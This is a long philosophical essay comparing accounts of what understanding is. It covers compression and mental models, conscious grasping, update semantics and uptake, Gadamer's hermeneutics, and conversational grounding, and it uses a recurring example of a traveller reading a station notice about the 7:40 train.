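With these laws and a few observations of Venus, Kepler could predict its position on later days to within a small fraction of a degree. He could not say why the planets moved this way. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained it, and they also covered moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Someone with only Kepler's laws would have to write out observations of the tides in full. When D includes all these things, Newton's laws give the lowest total.

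These measures of depth do not always agree. Large climate models and neural networks may predict very accurately, but they are too complicated for anyone to take in. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque" understanding. A historian's ideas about how empires fall, by contrast, are compact but don't predict much. The choice of λ determines which of these counts as deeper understanding, and Queloz and Beckmann think that different purposes call for different values of λ. So the formula ranks Brahe, Kepler and Newton but gives no single ranking of everyone.

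### Shorthand

A stenographer could have made Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, without getting any better at predicting where Venus would be next month. A program that makes a .zip file similarly abbreviates repeated strings in a text. Both satisfy the inequality, but neither needs to understand what the text is about.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the structure the stenographer has grasped is that of Brahe's notation. Her shorthand might work just as well on another catalogue that used the same terms. They therefore call compression a "shadow" that understanding casts. They reject Chaitin's view that the two are identical, and the similar view that Wilkenfeld defended in 2018. Their reply is sensible, but it means that the inequality alone can't show whether someone understands the planets, because we also have to find out what their model represents. Language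 model researchers face the same question when they ask whether a system has learned only patterns among words or also something about the things the words describe.

### Is the model only what explains the ability?

An ability theorist can accept that a model underlies everything an astronomer can do and still deny that the model is her understanding. The structure of a glass explains why it breaks when struck. A biscuit is fragile too, though its structure is different, because being fragile just means breaking easily. The ability theorist will say that a model similarly *explains* the astronomer's understanding, and that something quite different might explain understanding in another creature.

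Queloz and Beckmann make this reply easier by allowing models to be tacit. They credit a chess grandmaster with a model even if she cannot say what is wrong with a position she rightly dislikes. They say that such a model can consist of settled patterns in what a person notices and is disposed to infer. If so, having the model may consist only in having certain dispositions, and the two accounts are hard to tell apart.

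But the accounts disagree about Ned Block's imaginary machine. Its table of replies is at least as long as all the conversations it covers, so the table compresses nothing, and the machine doesn't understand those conversations on Queloz and Beckmann's definition. An ability theorist has to say either that the machine does understand or that there is something it can't do. The accounts also differ about the woman who has had a stroke. For a model theorist, she understands the notice if her model of the railway's week is intact and she can still use it in thought. The model theorist need not ask what she would do if someone could remove whatever stops her from responding. This seems a more natural way to describe her case.

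Behaviour can still be very good evidence that someone has a model. Queloz and Beckmann mention explaining something briefly from its principles, predicting new cases, solving hard and unfamiliar problems, and answering "what if" questions. They add that a person with a model tends to make mistakes that follow a pattern. If the traveller thinks that trains run to the Saturday timetable on Good Friday, she will be wrong about every train that day, whereas a man who is guessing will make mistakes with no pattern. Queloz and Beckmann call these signs fallible, and say that they work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show all of them consistently without a model. On this account, good answers can make it very likely that a person understands, but what we found inside her brain could in principle change our minds. The qualification about human agents also leaves open how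 far we can trust these signs in a machine.

### Two men listening to the French news

Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, argues in *Mental Reality* (1994) that there is a conscious experience of understanding. He imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. Both men hear the same sounds, but Strawson thinks their experiences are very different, because Jacques has an experience of understanding that Jack lacks and that is not just a matter of the sounds.

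One could object that Jacques and Jack may differ only in what they hear, picture and feel. French sounds different to people who know it, so Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears an unbroken stream. Jacques may also picture the flooded village in the news and feel sorry for the people there. This explanation is harder to believe for Longworth's sentence "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat." Readers already hear the separate words before they see how the sentence works, and something still seems to change when they see it.

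Even if Strawson is right that there is such an experience, it does not follow that understanding consists in having it. Unlike Jack, Jacques can also tell his wife which roads are closed. The experience might accompany understanding or result from it.

### Bourget on grasping

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, David Bourget (2015) claims that grasping something is a matter of conscious experience. He describes Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and is fully informed about the dangers. When a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, Jane quits for good, though nothing she has learned should change her estimate of the risk. Bourget thinks that she now *grasps* what she only believed before.

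He holds that to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. At other times, even when asleep, a person grasps it, he says, if she is disposed to have this experience when she needs to. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney defends the related view that we grasp something by matching what we experience with what we are thinking about.

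Bourget argues mainly against the view that grasping a proposition consists in being able to draw the right inferences from it and act accordingly. One of his arguments concerns the volume of the Sun, which is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Bourget can infer from this, for example, that the Sun is larger than his house, but he says that he doesn't really grasp how big it is. A figure ten times as large would have made no difference to what was going through his mind. Similarly, a person who has never seen colours might be able to draw more inferences about red than most people who have. Knut Nordby, who was completely colour-blind, wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour could not help him to understand what colours really are.

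Conversely, Bourget thinks someone who looks at a sheet of paper grasps its shape perfectly, even if she can't work out that two identical triangles would make the same shape. He also asks how many inferences a person must be able to draw to grasp a proposition. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and people can draw only finitely many of them, so if grasp were measured by the proportion a person can draw, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero. If it were measured by what a perfect reasoner would infer, everyone's grasp of everything would be complete.

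This last argument doesn't affect accounts that don't measure understanding as a proportion, such as Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's, which requires only sufficient abilities in a given context. The arguments about size and colour are more interesting. Bourget's later paper *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* describes Tara, a twelve-year-old who has read that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She is good at maths and can reason about this fact perfectly well, but she grasps it only when she sees a scale drawing. An ability theorist could reply that Tara has also gained an ability, since she can now see at a glance that another drawing makes the Earth far too big, which she would have had to calculate before. This reply is harder to make about colour, because a colour-blind person with the right instrument could sort tomatoes as well as anyone. He still couldn't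 recognise red by sight or picture it, but Bourget could answer that these are just abilities to have certain experiences.

But what Bourget calls grasping may not be what we usually mean by understanding a sentence. He knows what "The Sun has a volume of 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres" means and can use it in calculations, but he seems to lack a further appreciation of the fact. The traveller may read the station notice in a second while looking for her ticket, and notice no experience except seeing the board. Bourget replies that we probably have many experiences of meaning that we fail to notice, because noticing them takes mental effort that we need for other things. He may be right, but Strawson's example is no evidence for experiences that people can't notice, since it is persuasive because the difference between Jacques and Jack seems obvious to anyone who thinks about it.

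### Feeling that one understands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher of science Henk de Regt with distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and with arguing that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theories can make people feel that they understand world events, and a correct explanation may not give them that feeling. Bourget accepts that either can occur without the other, but says that this is no objection to his theory. On his view, grasping that the 7:40 does not run on Saturdays means having an experience of *that*, not a feeling of having understood the notice.

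The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that the feeling of understanding can be misleading. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same illusion, describes their procedure. They first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, including zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally they rated their understanding again.

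Rozenblit and Keil used variations of this procedure and found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanisms. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, looked for the illusion in children between kindergarten and fourth grade. Later researchers have reported it in experts as well as novices.

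The reason the ratings fall is less clear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works inside. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. If so, many participants were right that they understood something about zips, but not what the experimenters were asking about. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things. This suggests that people may become less sure of themselves in general, as well as discovering a gap in what they know about zips.

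Even so, the experiments support de Regt's claim that the feeling is not sufficient. They also fit the model account well. Keil (2003) says in *Folkscience* that people have skeletal frameworks of expectations, fill them in on the spot, and rely on other people for much of the rest. Someone with such a framework could easily mistake it for a detailed model until she has to write down the steps. The experiments do not refute Bourget, who can say that the participants had never had the mechanism of a zip before their minds. But they suggest that asking people whether they understand something is a poor way to find out.

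That matters more for Bourget than for the others, because on his view correct answers could never settle whether a person grasps what she is saying. She might draw every inference perfectly and still lack the experience, like the colour-blind expert on red. We can reasonably assume that other people who behave as we do have similar experiences, since their brains are much like ours, but we can't assume this about a computer. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* reports that some researchers think computers needn't be conscious to understand, as long as they match or exceed human performance in certain tasks. If Bourget is right about grasping, a computer with no experiences would grasp nothing, however well it performed.

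## Understanding as a capacity to be changed by what one hears or reads

On Friday evening, the traveller planned to get up early and catch the 7:40, but she dropped the plan after looking at the board. The man beside her, who can't read English, looked at the same board and still planned to catch the 7:40. Some philosophers start from this difference. They hold that a person understands something if hearing or reading it can change her in a way that depends on what it means, but they disagree about what has to change.

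### Habits, readiness, information and outlook

Charles Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, used the word "interpretant" for the effect of a sign on the person who interprets it. In a manuscript from about 1907, he describes several kinds. A piece of music produces feelings. An officer's shout of "Ground arms!" produces an effort, as the soldiers bring their musket butts down. A sign that expresses a concept also has an effect on thought. This effect may be another sign, as when the traveller puts the notice into her own words, but then we can ask what effect *that* sign has, and so on. Peirce thought that the series has to end in something that doesn't itself need interpreting, and that this can only be a change of habit, meaning a change in how the person tends to act. In the traveller's case, the change is that she no longer sets her alarm on Friday nights.

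Such a habit can form without practice, when someone hears of an event and imagines how to respond to one like it. Peirce recalled a family meal at which burning spirit fell on a woman's muslin dress, and his younger brother Herbert instantly jumped up and did the right thing. Herbert explained that he had often imagined what one ought to do ever since he heard of the death of Mrs Longfellow, the poet's wife, whose dress had caught fire.

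Peirce's account suits the notice, which is about Saturdays in general, but it suits "The 7:40 left a minute ago" less well. A passenger who hears this will stop running, but it is hard to say which of her habits has changed.

The British information theorist Donald MacKay had a version that works better for single occasions. Logan (2012), in *What Is Information?*, says it began as an objection to the engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon measured the information in a signal by its improbability, regardless of its meaning, so a line of random letters could carry more information than the station notice. Three years later, at a conference on cybernetics, MacKay proposed defining information as the change in the receiver's mind-set instead. Logan says Shannon's definition prevailed because Shannon could measure his quantity and prove theorems about it, while nobody could measure MacKay's.

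MacKay developed the idea in papers over the following years, collected in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969). He thought of a person as ready, at any moment, to do many different things depending on what comes up. A message selects one state of readiness from all those she could be in, and that state is its meaning for her. The traveller is now ready to look for a bus if she has to be in town on Saturday, and to correct a friend who offers to meet her off the 7:40. She may never do either. Similarly, a signalman who moves the points on an empty line changes where a train would go, even if no train comes. MacKay also distinguished the readiness a sender intends from the readiness the message produces. If the traveller comes away ready to look for a bus on Sunday, she has misunderstood.

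In *Defaults in update semantics* (1996), the Dutch logician Frank Veltman proposed that you know what a sentence means if you know how it changes the information state of "anyone who accepts the news conveyed by it". A person's information state is the set of possibilities they have not yet ruled out. Veltman offered this slogan in place of the traditional one, which says that you know what a sentence means if you know the conditions under which it is true.

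The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that a reader comes to a text with assumptions, most of which she has never noticed. He called them prejudices, but not as a criticism, because nobody could begin to read without any. She notices an assumption when the text conflicts with it, and to understand the text she has to accept that the assumption may be wrong. In Plato's *Crito*, for example, Socrates refuses to escape from prison because he thinks he owes obedience to the laws of Athens, even though the jury condemned him unjustly. A reader who assumes that nobody owes an unjust court anything could work out why an Athenian might have thought otherwise, but Gadamer wants her to ask whether Socrates was right.

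### Crossing out possibilities

Only Veltman's version is exact enough to calculate with. Suppose the traveller wants to know just two things, whether the 7:40 runs on Saturdays and whether it runs on Sundays. There are four possibilities:

| Possibility | Saturdays | Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| a | runs | runs |
| b | runs | does not run |
| c | does not run | runs |
| d | does not run | does not run |

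If she has no idea which of these is right, her information state s is {a, b, c, d}. When she accepts a sentence φ, her new state is

s[φ] = the members of s in which φ holds

Let φ be "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays." It holds in c and d, so s[φ] = {c, d}. The two remaining possibilities differ only about Sundays, which the notice doesn't cover.

On her way out she reads the notice again. Now φ holds in every remaining possibility, so {c, d}[φ] = {c, d}, and the second reading changes nothing. Veltman defines acceptance in this way, so that a person accepts φ if updating with φ would leave her state unchanged.

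He also gives rules for working out the change that a longer sentence makes. For a negative sentence, one removes the possibilities that the positive sentence would keep. "The 7:40 runs on Saturdays" would keep {a, b}, and removing these from s leaves {c, d}, as before. For a sentence with "or", one updates s with each half separately and combines the results, so "The 7:40 runs on Saturdays or it runs on Sundays" leaves {a, b, c}. Someone who knows these rules and what the simplest sentences do can work out the change for a sentence she has never seen.

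Veltman himself points out that the new slogan adds nothing to the old one for sentences like these. Updating with φ means keeping only the possibilities in which φ is true, so anyone who knows when φ is true knows what change it makes.

The two slogans differ over words like "might". Suppose a friend says "The 7:40 might run on Saturdays." On Veltman's analysis, the traveller should test her information against this, not add to it. If at least one of her remaining possibilities has the train running on Saturdays, her state stays as it was. If none does, the update leaves her with no possibilities at all, so she shouldn't accept what her friend said. She can therefore agree with her friend before she reads the notice but not afterwards. In Veltman's own example, someone hears a knock at the door and says "Maybe it's John", and then "It's Mary." This makes sense, but it would be silly to then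 repeat "Maybe it's John." There is no set of possibilities in which it *might* be John, because whether it might be depends on what the speaker knows.

Sometimes a hearer can't perform the update. Veltman's example is "He is just joking", said to someone who doesn't know who "he" is. The traveller has the same trouble when she sees a photograph of a notice at an unnamed station, because she doesn't know which railway's trains to cross out.

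Suppose a woman is sure that the train runs on Saturdays. Her state is {a, b}, and φ holds in neither possibility, so neither remains. Veltman says she would have to revise her information before she could accept the notice, but his rules don't cover how to do this. Still, if she can see that the notice contradicts what she thought, she has understood it.

Sentences that rule nothing out are more of a problem. "Either the 7:40 runs on Saturdays or it doesn't" leaves every information state unchanged, and so does "Either the 7:40 runs on Sundays or it doesn't." If understanding a sentence were only knowing its overall effect, anyone who understood the first would understand the second, even if she had never learned the word "Sundays". An update theorist can reply that she also has to know how the parts produce that effect, and the parts of the two sentences make different changes. This reply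 works, but it means that what someone understands depends on how she gets from one state to the next as well as on the states themselves.

### Uptake and mere effect

A shout in a foreign language can make the traveller jump, and a hypothetical drug could make her believe that there is no 7:40 on Saturdays. She has understood nothing in either case, so the account must require uptake, which is a change that happens because of what the material means, and treat any other change as a mere effect.

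The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin used "uptake" more narrowly, for a hearer's recognition of what a speaker means and of what he is doing in saying it, such as warning her. On his view, a speaker hasn't warned someone who doesn't take in the warning, and frightening her is a separate effect. The same words often produce both uptake and other effects. If a guard shouts "Stand back!" so loudly that a passenger drops her coffee and steps away from the edge, the step is probably uptake, but the spilt coffee is only an effect of the noise.

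It isn't always obvious where to draw the line. *On Messages* (Scott, 2017) applies the word "message" even to a mechanical signal that triggers a standard response in the system that decodes it. A ticket barrier opens for today's ticket and stays shut for yesterday's, so its response depends, in a way, on the ticket's content. But it has only two responses, like the porter who has learned to shake his head on Fridays, and most people would want a much wider range before they called this uptake. Petrilli's *Beyond Communication of the Same with the Same* finds a related contrast between recognising a sign and responding to it in the work of the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin.

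Hypnosis is a harder case than the shout, because hypnotic suggestions generally work through their meaning. If a hypnotist tells a man that his left arm is getting lighter, the left arm rises and the right one doesn't. It seems best to say that the man understood the sentence, and that the hypnosis explains why he believes it for no good reason. Paul Grice made a similar distinction in a 1957 article. He thought that when a speaker means something by a remark, he intends the hearer's recognition of his intention to be a *reason* for her response, and not merely a cause of it. The traveller can give her reason for thinking that there is no train, namely that the notice says so. The hypnotised man has no reason to give, but he understood what the hypnotist said, so understanding does not require responding for a reason.

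The account is circular if "because of what it means" just means "because she understood it". One way to avoid this is to consider how the change would vary with the words. The traveller would have ruled out different possibilities if the notice had said "Sundays", but the same ones if the railway had painted it in green capitals. Over a wide range of sentences, if she accepted a sentence, she would rule out exactly the possibilities in which it is false. This explanation doesn't mention understanding, and it excludes the drug, which would have had the same effect whatever was printed on the bottle.

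It does mention truth and falsity, so it assumes that the sentences already mean something. This is harmless if English speakers in general have settled what the notice means and the only question is whether this traveller understands it. It is a problem for anyone who also wants to explain the meaning of a sentence by its effects on people. They would have to say whose responses count, and answering "those of people who understand it" would make the explanation circular again. The ability account is in a similar position, since it relies on a standard of success that it doesn't explain.

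The proposal also has a gap. Suppose the man who reads no English holds up his phone to the notice and hears a translation in his own language. His information would vary with the words just as the traveller's does, but he still can't read the notice. Philosophers call this causal deviance, because the right cause produces the right effect by the wrong route. It has long been a problem for causal theories of perception and knowledge, and Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, suggests that the concept of information may help with it there. The concept doesn't help much with the man and his phone, because the phone does pass on the information.

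To exclude him, we have to add that the change must come about through the reader's own command of English. But "command of English" is so close to "understanding of English" that the condition risks being circular. To avoid the circle, we have to say something about how the change comes about, for instance that the reader connects these words with rules like Veltman's and applies the rules herself. Her understanding then depends partly on her inner workings, as the model theorists said.

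### Lies, old news and forgetting

People often understand what they hear or read without being changed by it. A friend who likes practical jokes tells the traveller that the railway has scrapped the 7:40. She doesn't believe him, and she goes on expecting the train on weekdays. But she understood him, or she wouldn't have known what to disbelieve.

The traveller understands the lie because of how her information *would* change if she believed it. One could say instead that her information did change, because she now knows that her friend *said* the railway had scrapped the train, whereas Jack, listening to the news in a language he doesn't speak, learns only that somebody is talking. That is fair, but it makes understanding a remark the same as learning what the speaker said, which the man with the phone can also do, so it is better to rely on Veltman's word "accepts".

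The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following Spinoza, has argued that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it and need a second step to reject it, so hearers do believe lies, at least briefly. In an experiment that Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone published in 1990, participants read statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words and learned after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone then interrupted them and they had to press a button. The interruptions made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not to remember true ones as false. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues failed to find this effect for statements that are informative even when false, so it may not be general. Even if Gilbert is right, the traveller still understands her friend's lie five minutes later, when she no longer believes it.

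Another difficulty is that a reader can understand a text that tells him nothing new. The stationmaster put up the notice himself, so he learns nothing by reading it. A cleaner at the station who reads no English, but has learned the timetable from her colleagues, learns nothing from the notice either. Only the stationmaster understands it. The difference is that he could have learned about Saturdays from the notice if he hadn't already known. MacKay's definition allows for this, because a message can select a state that the receiver is already in. To tell the stationmaster from the cleaner, a tester would have to put up a notice containing something neither of them knew. Anyone who tests an AI system on a text from its training data has the same problem.

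So a capacity for change fits both cases better than actual change does. But a general capacity is not enough for understanding a particular notice at a particular time. On Tuesday the stationmaster reads the board carefully to check the wording. On Wednesday his eyes pass over it while he is thinking about lunch. His command of English is the same on both days, and he learns nothing new about the trains on either, but he takes in the notice only on Tuesday. If someone had changed "Saturdays" to "Sundays", he would have noticed on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. He had the general capacity on both days, but he had the specific one only on Tuesday, when he was attending to the words and they could affect him.

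Someone who understands a notice and then forgets it is less of a problem for this view, because the change happened but didn't last. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories. He could still follow a conversation, but he forgot it minutes later. On Veltman's account, his information changed and then changed back. The case is harder for Peirce's account, since it seems odd to call something a habit if it is gone before anyone can act on it. Peirce could allow habits that last two minutes, but these would be hard to distinguish from what MacKay called readiness.

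This account differs from the ability account, although both treat understanding as a disposition. An ability, as defined earlier, is a disposition to succeed at something when one *tries*, and the traveller didn't try. Nobody who reads English well can look at "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays" and choose not to understand it. In this respect her capacity is more like the fragility of a glass. The capacity can also survive in someone who is unable to do anything. If the woman who no longer responds after her stroke hears that her daughter is coming on Thursday, and as a result expects her then, she has understood, even though nobody else can tell. That is so on Veltman's version, but it is less clear on Peirce's or MacKay's, because it is hard to say what someone who can't act is ready to do.

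### When the reader's outlook is at stake

A person's habits, readiness and information can all change while her thinking about everything except trains stays the same. Gadamer's much stronger claim concerns the assumptions she brings to whatever she reads.

*Understanding as Transformative Activity* (Vendrell Ferran 2023) uses a distinction from the philosopher L. A. Paul that helps separate the two claims. An experience is epistemically transformative if it gives someone new information, as when she eats durian for the first time and learns what it tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, as becoming a parent may do. Vendrell Ferran thinks that the effort to understand a novel can be personally transformative, for instance when a reader comes to see a familiar situation completely differently. But she doesn't say that a reader whose values stay the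 same has failed to understand the novel.

In *Why Natural Language Processing is Not Reading*, Culbertson (2025) says that people who read closely connect a text with their own situation and use it to reinforce, refine or criticise their beliefs and habits. A reader who finds psychoanalytic theory largely convincing, for example, may begin to notice the patterns it describes among her friends. Culbertson accepts that such a reader also has to make sense of the sentences, but she thinks close readers are looking for meaning in a different sense as well. Her account includes reinforcing beliefs, so a reader can read closely and still keep the beliefs she started with.

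Critics of the stronger claim say that it confuses understanding a text with being persuaded or moved by it. In the 1960s, the American literary critic E. D. Hirsch argued against Gadamer that a text's *meaning* differs from its *significance* for a particular reader. An author may come to dislike a book he was once proud of, though its meaning hasn't changed. A historian of Nazism who knows a pamphlet well enough to say how its author would have answered any objection clearly understands it, even if she has never considered that he might be right.

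A changed outlook does not show that a reader has understood. A man might read Thoreau's *Walden*, give up his job and move to a hut in the woods, convinced that Thoreau wanted everyone to do this. The book has changed his life, but he has misunderstood it, because Thoreau says in it that he would not have anyone adopt his mode of living on any account.

Gadamer can reply that putting an assumption at risk doesn't mean giving it up. Someone who reads the *Crito* may take Socrates seriously and still conclude that he should have escaped. This answers the charge that Gadamer confuses understanding with persuasion, but it doesn't address the case of the historian, who never put anything at risk. Gadamer also sometimes ties understanding closely to agreement. First Things' *Understanding understanding* quotes him as saying that people mostly understand one another immediately, or else communicate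 until they agree. It also reports Joel Weinsheimer's explanation that Gadamer was opposing the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, who had treated understanding as one person's grasp of another, whatever the other was talking about. Gadamer thought that we begin to reconstruct how someone arrived at his opinion only when a long discussion has failed to produce mutual understanding. The historian does more or less this kind of reconstruction with the pamphlet, and on Gadamer's view understanding doesn't normally work that way.

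This is hard to accept as an account of comprehension, but it contains good advice. Gadamer says that readers should presume a text is coherent and true until this proves impossible. A reader who is sure from the first page that Socrates is wrong may think he argues that citizens must always obey. In the dialogue, the laws of Athens say that citizens may either obey the laws or persuade them that they are wrong. The reader would probably have noticed this if she had been more willing to think that Socrates had a point. A reader's refusal to take a text seriously is therefore some evidence that she has misread it, but the example of the historian shows that it isn't proof.

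Gadamer's claim is more plausible about understanding a subject than about understanding a text. Someone who reads the *Crito* to find out what Plato wrote can leave her own opinions out of it, but someone who reads it to understand what citizens owe to the law can't, because her opinions on that subject are what she is trying to improve. Gadamer mainly had this second reader in mind. He compared her reading to a conversation with the text about a shared question, although Plato can't correct her when she misunderstands him.

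## Understanding as something people establish together in conversation

People in conversation correct one another all the time, which Plato can't do with his readers. Some psychologists, sociologists and philosophers think we can learn a lot about understanding from this. On their account, a hearer does more than take in a remark and either understand it or not. She and the speaker work out together whether she has understood it, and they continue until both are satisfied.

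### What the next turn shows

In the 1960s and 1970s the American sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis, the detailed study of recordings of ordinary talk. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), they observed that "a turn's talk will display its speaker's understanding of a prior turn's talk". The first speaker can tell from the reply how the other person understood her remark. If he misunderstood it, she can correct him in her next turn.

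Suppose the traveller rings her husband from the station and says, "The 7:40 doesn't run on Saturdays." He says, "Then I'll pick you up from work tomorrow night." She says, "No, I mean the 7:40 in the morning." "Oh," he says, "so you need a lift *in*."

The husband is only trying to offer her a lift, but his offer also shows how he took her remark, because it makes sense only if he thinks she was talking about the evening train home. She therefore discovers a misunderstanding that neither of them had noticed. Her "No, I mean" begins a repair, the conversation analysts' term for dealing with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. His second reply shows how he took the repair, and she can accept his understanding by thanking him or correct him again.

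In the title of a 1992 article, Schegloff called repair after the next turn "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity" (shared understanding). If the traveller doesn't correct the mistake after hearing the offer, nothing in the ordinary course of conversation will bring it up again, and her husband may be waiting outside an empty office on Saturday night.

People can also show without words how they took a remark. Linell, in *On the Lookout for Dialogue*, discusses an exchange between Marty, a visiting researcher, and Loes, a receptionist who also looked after the supplies. Marty asked whether she had a calendar. Loes said "yeah" and reached for the one on her desk. He could tell from this that she had misunderstood him, so he asked whether she had one that hangs on the wall. She said, "oh, you WANT one."

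Researchers, too, can use the next turn to check their interpretation of a remark against how the addressee took it. But the next turn reveals a misunderstanding only if the addressee would have replied differently had he understood. The reply "What a nuisance", for example, would have made sense whichever train he had in mind.

### Claiming and demonstrating

In his lectures, Sacks distinguished *claiming* to understand something from *demonstrating* that one does. In one example, somebody asks an acquaintance where he is staying, hears "Pacific Palisades", and says, "Oh, at the west side of town." The asker has to know where Pacific Palisades is to say this, so he demonstrates some understanding of the answer, whereas by saying "I see" he would only have claimed to understand it.

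If the traveller's husband had answered her first remark with "Right", he would have been sincere and she would have had no reason to correct him. People also claim to understand out of politeness, or to get off the phone. Even an honest claim is no more reliable than the person's judgment of their own understanding, and Rozenblit and Keil's experiments with zips and can openers suggest that people can judge this poorly.

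A demonstration is better evidence, but how much better depends on which alternatives it rules out. When the husband said "so you need a lift in", his wife had already told him she didn't mean the evening train, which left only one other 7:40 she could have meant. A correct first reply would have been stronger evidence, because at that point he could easily have got it wrong.

### Clark and Schaefer's model

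Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, built a detailed model from observations like these. Earlier theories mostly assumed that once a speaker has uttered the right sentence at the right time, its content joins the common ground, the information that people in a conversation assume they all take for granted. But this can fail if the listener mishears or misunderstands. Suppose Ann tells Bob, "She's leaving," meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted, or hear "She's sleeping." He may think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob will then have different ideas of what is common ground, and their later remarks may increase the difference. Veltman's update rules describe how a person's information changes when they accept a sentence, but not how the speaker finds out whether that change happened.

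Clark and Schaefer see adding something to a conversation as a collective act, like shaking hands. Ann can't shake hands with an unconscious man, even if she pumps his hand. Similarly, she hasn't succeeded in asking Bob a question if he hasn't taken it in.

A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the *presentation* phase, speaker A utters something for listener B to consider, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B understands. In the *acceptance* phase, B gives evidence that he believes he understands, assuming that once A registers this evidence, A will also believe that B understands. They are trying to meet what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion, which requires A and B to mutually believe that B has understood what A meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

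Clark and Schaefer tested the model on a large collection of British conversations that researchers had secretly recorded in and around universities. In one, a man asks another, "how much does Norman get off". The second man says "pardon", the first repeats the question, and the second answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday". The first man then says "m". The second man claims to have understood by saying "oh", and his answer shows that he took the question to be about days off. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have displayed a misunderstanding. The two men can conclude that the first succeeded in asking his question only after he has let the answer stand.

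B can give evidence of five main kinds, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest. If the traveller tells her husband over dinner that the 7:40 doesn't run on Saturdays, he can:

1. keep looking at her and listening (continued attention);
2. start on whatever would be relevant next, such as "How will you get to work, then?";
3. nod or say "uh huh" (acknowledgement);
4. show what he took her to mean, perhaps with "So there's no early train tomorrow" (demonstration);
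5. repeat all or part of what she said, word for word (display).

This ranking is odd in places. Repeating a remark verbatim is excellent evidence of having *heard* it, but someone with a good ear and no English could do that. In Clark and Schaefer's example of a display, one person gives a book's identification number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. There is little to understand there beyond which characters the speaker said. With most remarks, a relevant question is better evidence of understanding than a nod, as Sacks's distinction would suggest.

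The model also faces a regress. If B says "m" to accept A's remark, then A has to accept that "m", and so on. Clark and Schaefer reply that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. For example, after B repeats "F six two", A says "yes", and B accepts the "yes" just by moving on to "thanks very much". The computer scientist David Traum suggests stopping the regress earlier. He hypothesizes that an utterance doesn't need an acknowledgement insofar as it only responds to something already said.

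How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing and what means of communication they have. A clerk booking seats for a school party will read the train time back, while a husband who only has to know when to start the car may just nod. In an analysis of questions and answers from the same recordings, Anna-Brita Stenström found that the questioner followed up 41% of answers with something like "m". As the model predicts, the figure was higher on the telephone, where nobody can see a nod, than face to face (50% against 36%). Clark and Schaefer acknowledge that the recordings couldn't show how often people relied on continued attention, because the transcripts don't mark gestures or eye contact. Continued attention is also the least convincing of the five kinds of evidence, since Jack could have given the French news the same attention.

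Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, say that understanding can never be perfect, so people aim only for as much as their purposes require. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove similarly let the context determine which abilities are sufficient. But Clark and Schaefer's criterion concerns what the two people *believe* about B's understanding, and they may be wrong. It also uses the word "understood", so it can't explain what understanding is. Someone who thinks that Bob's understanding is an ability, a mental model or a change in his information can accept all of Clark and Schaefer's model as a description of how Ann and Bob assure themselves that he has understood.

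### Taking part and listening in

An interactional account can therefore make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that interaction *reveals* whether people understand, and the examples so far leave little doubt about that. A stronger claim is that interaction *produces* understanding that people would not otherwise have. The strongest is that understanding *is* a property of the interaction and belongs to the people together, not to either of them separately.

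In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark reported an experiment that bears on the claim about production. Two people, a director and a matcher, each had the same twelve tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. The director had to get the matcher to arrange them in a particular order. The two could talk freely, and they repeated the task several times with the same figures. Overhearers listened to tapes of these conversations and tried to arrange the figures too. Some heard everything from the start, while others started listening in the third round.

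The matchers were more accurate than even the overhearers who had heard every word, and the overhearers who joined late did worse still. If understanding a description required only knowing English and hearing the words, the overhearers who heard everything should have done as well as the matchers.

Catchpole (2006), in *Interaction in dialogue*, lists the advantages that Schober and Clark thought the matchers had. A matcher could work on a description with the director, make sure that they had understood each other, and settle on a way of seeing the figure that suited them both. A director might start with a long description of somebody skating with both arms stuck out in front, and later say only "the ice skater". An overhearer who sees the figure as a chicken can't say so, and can't stop the director from going on to the next figure once the matcher is ready.

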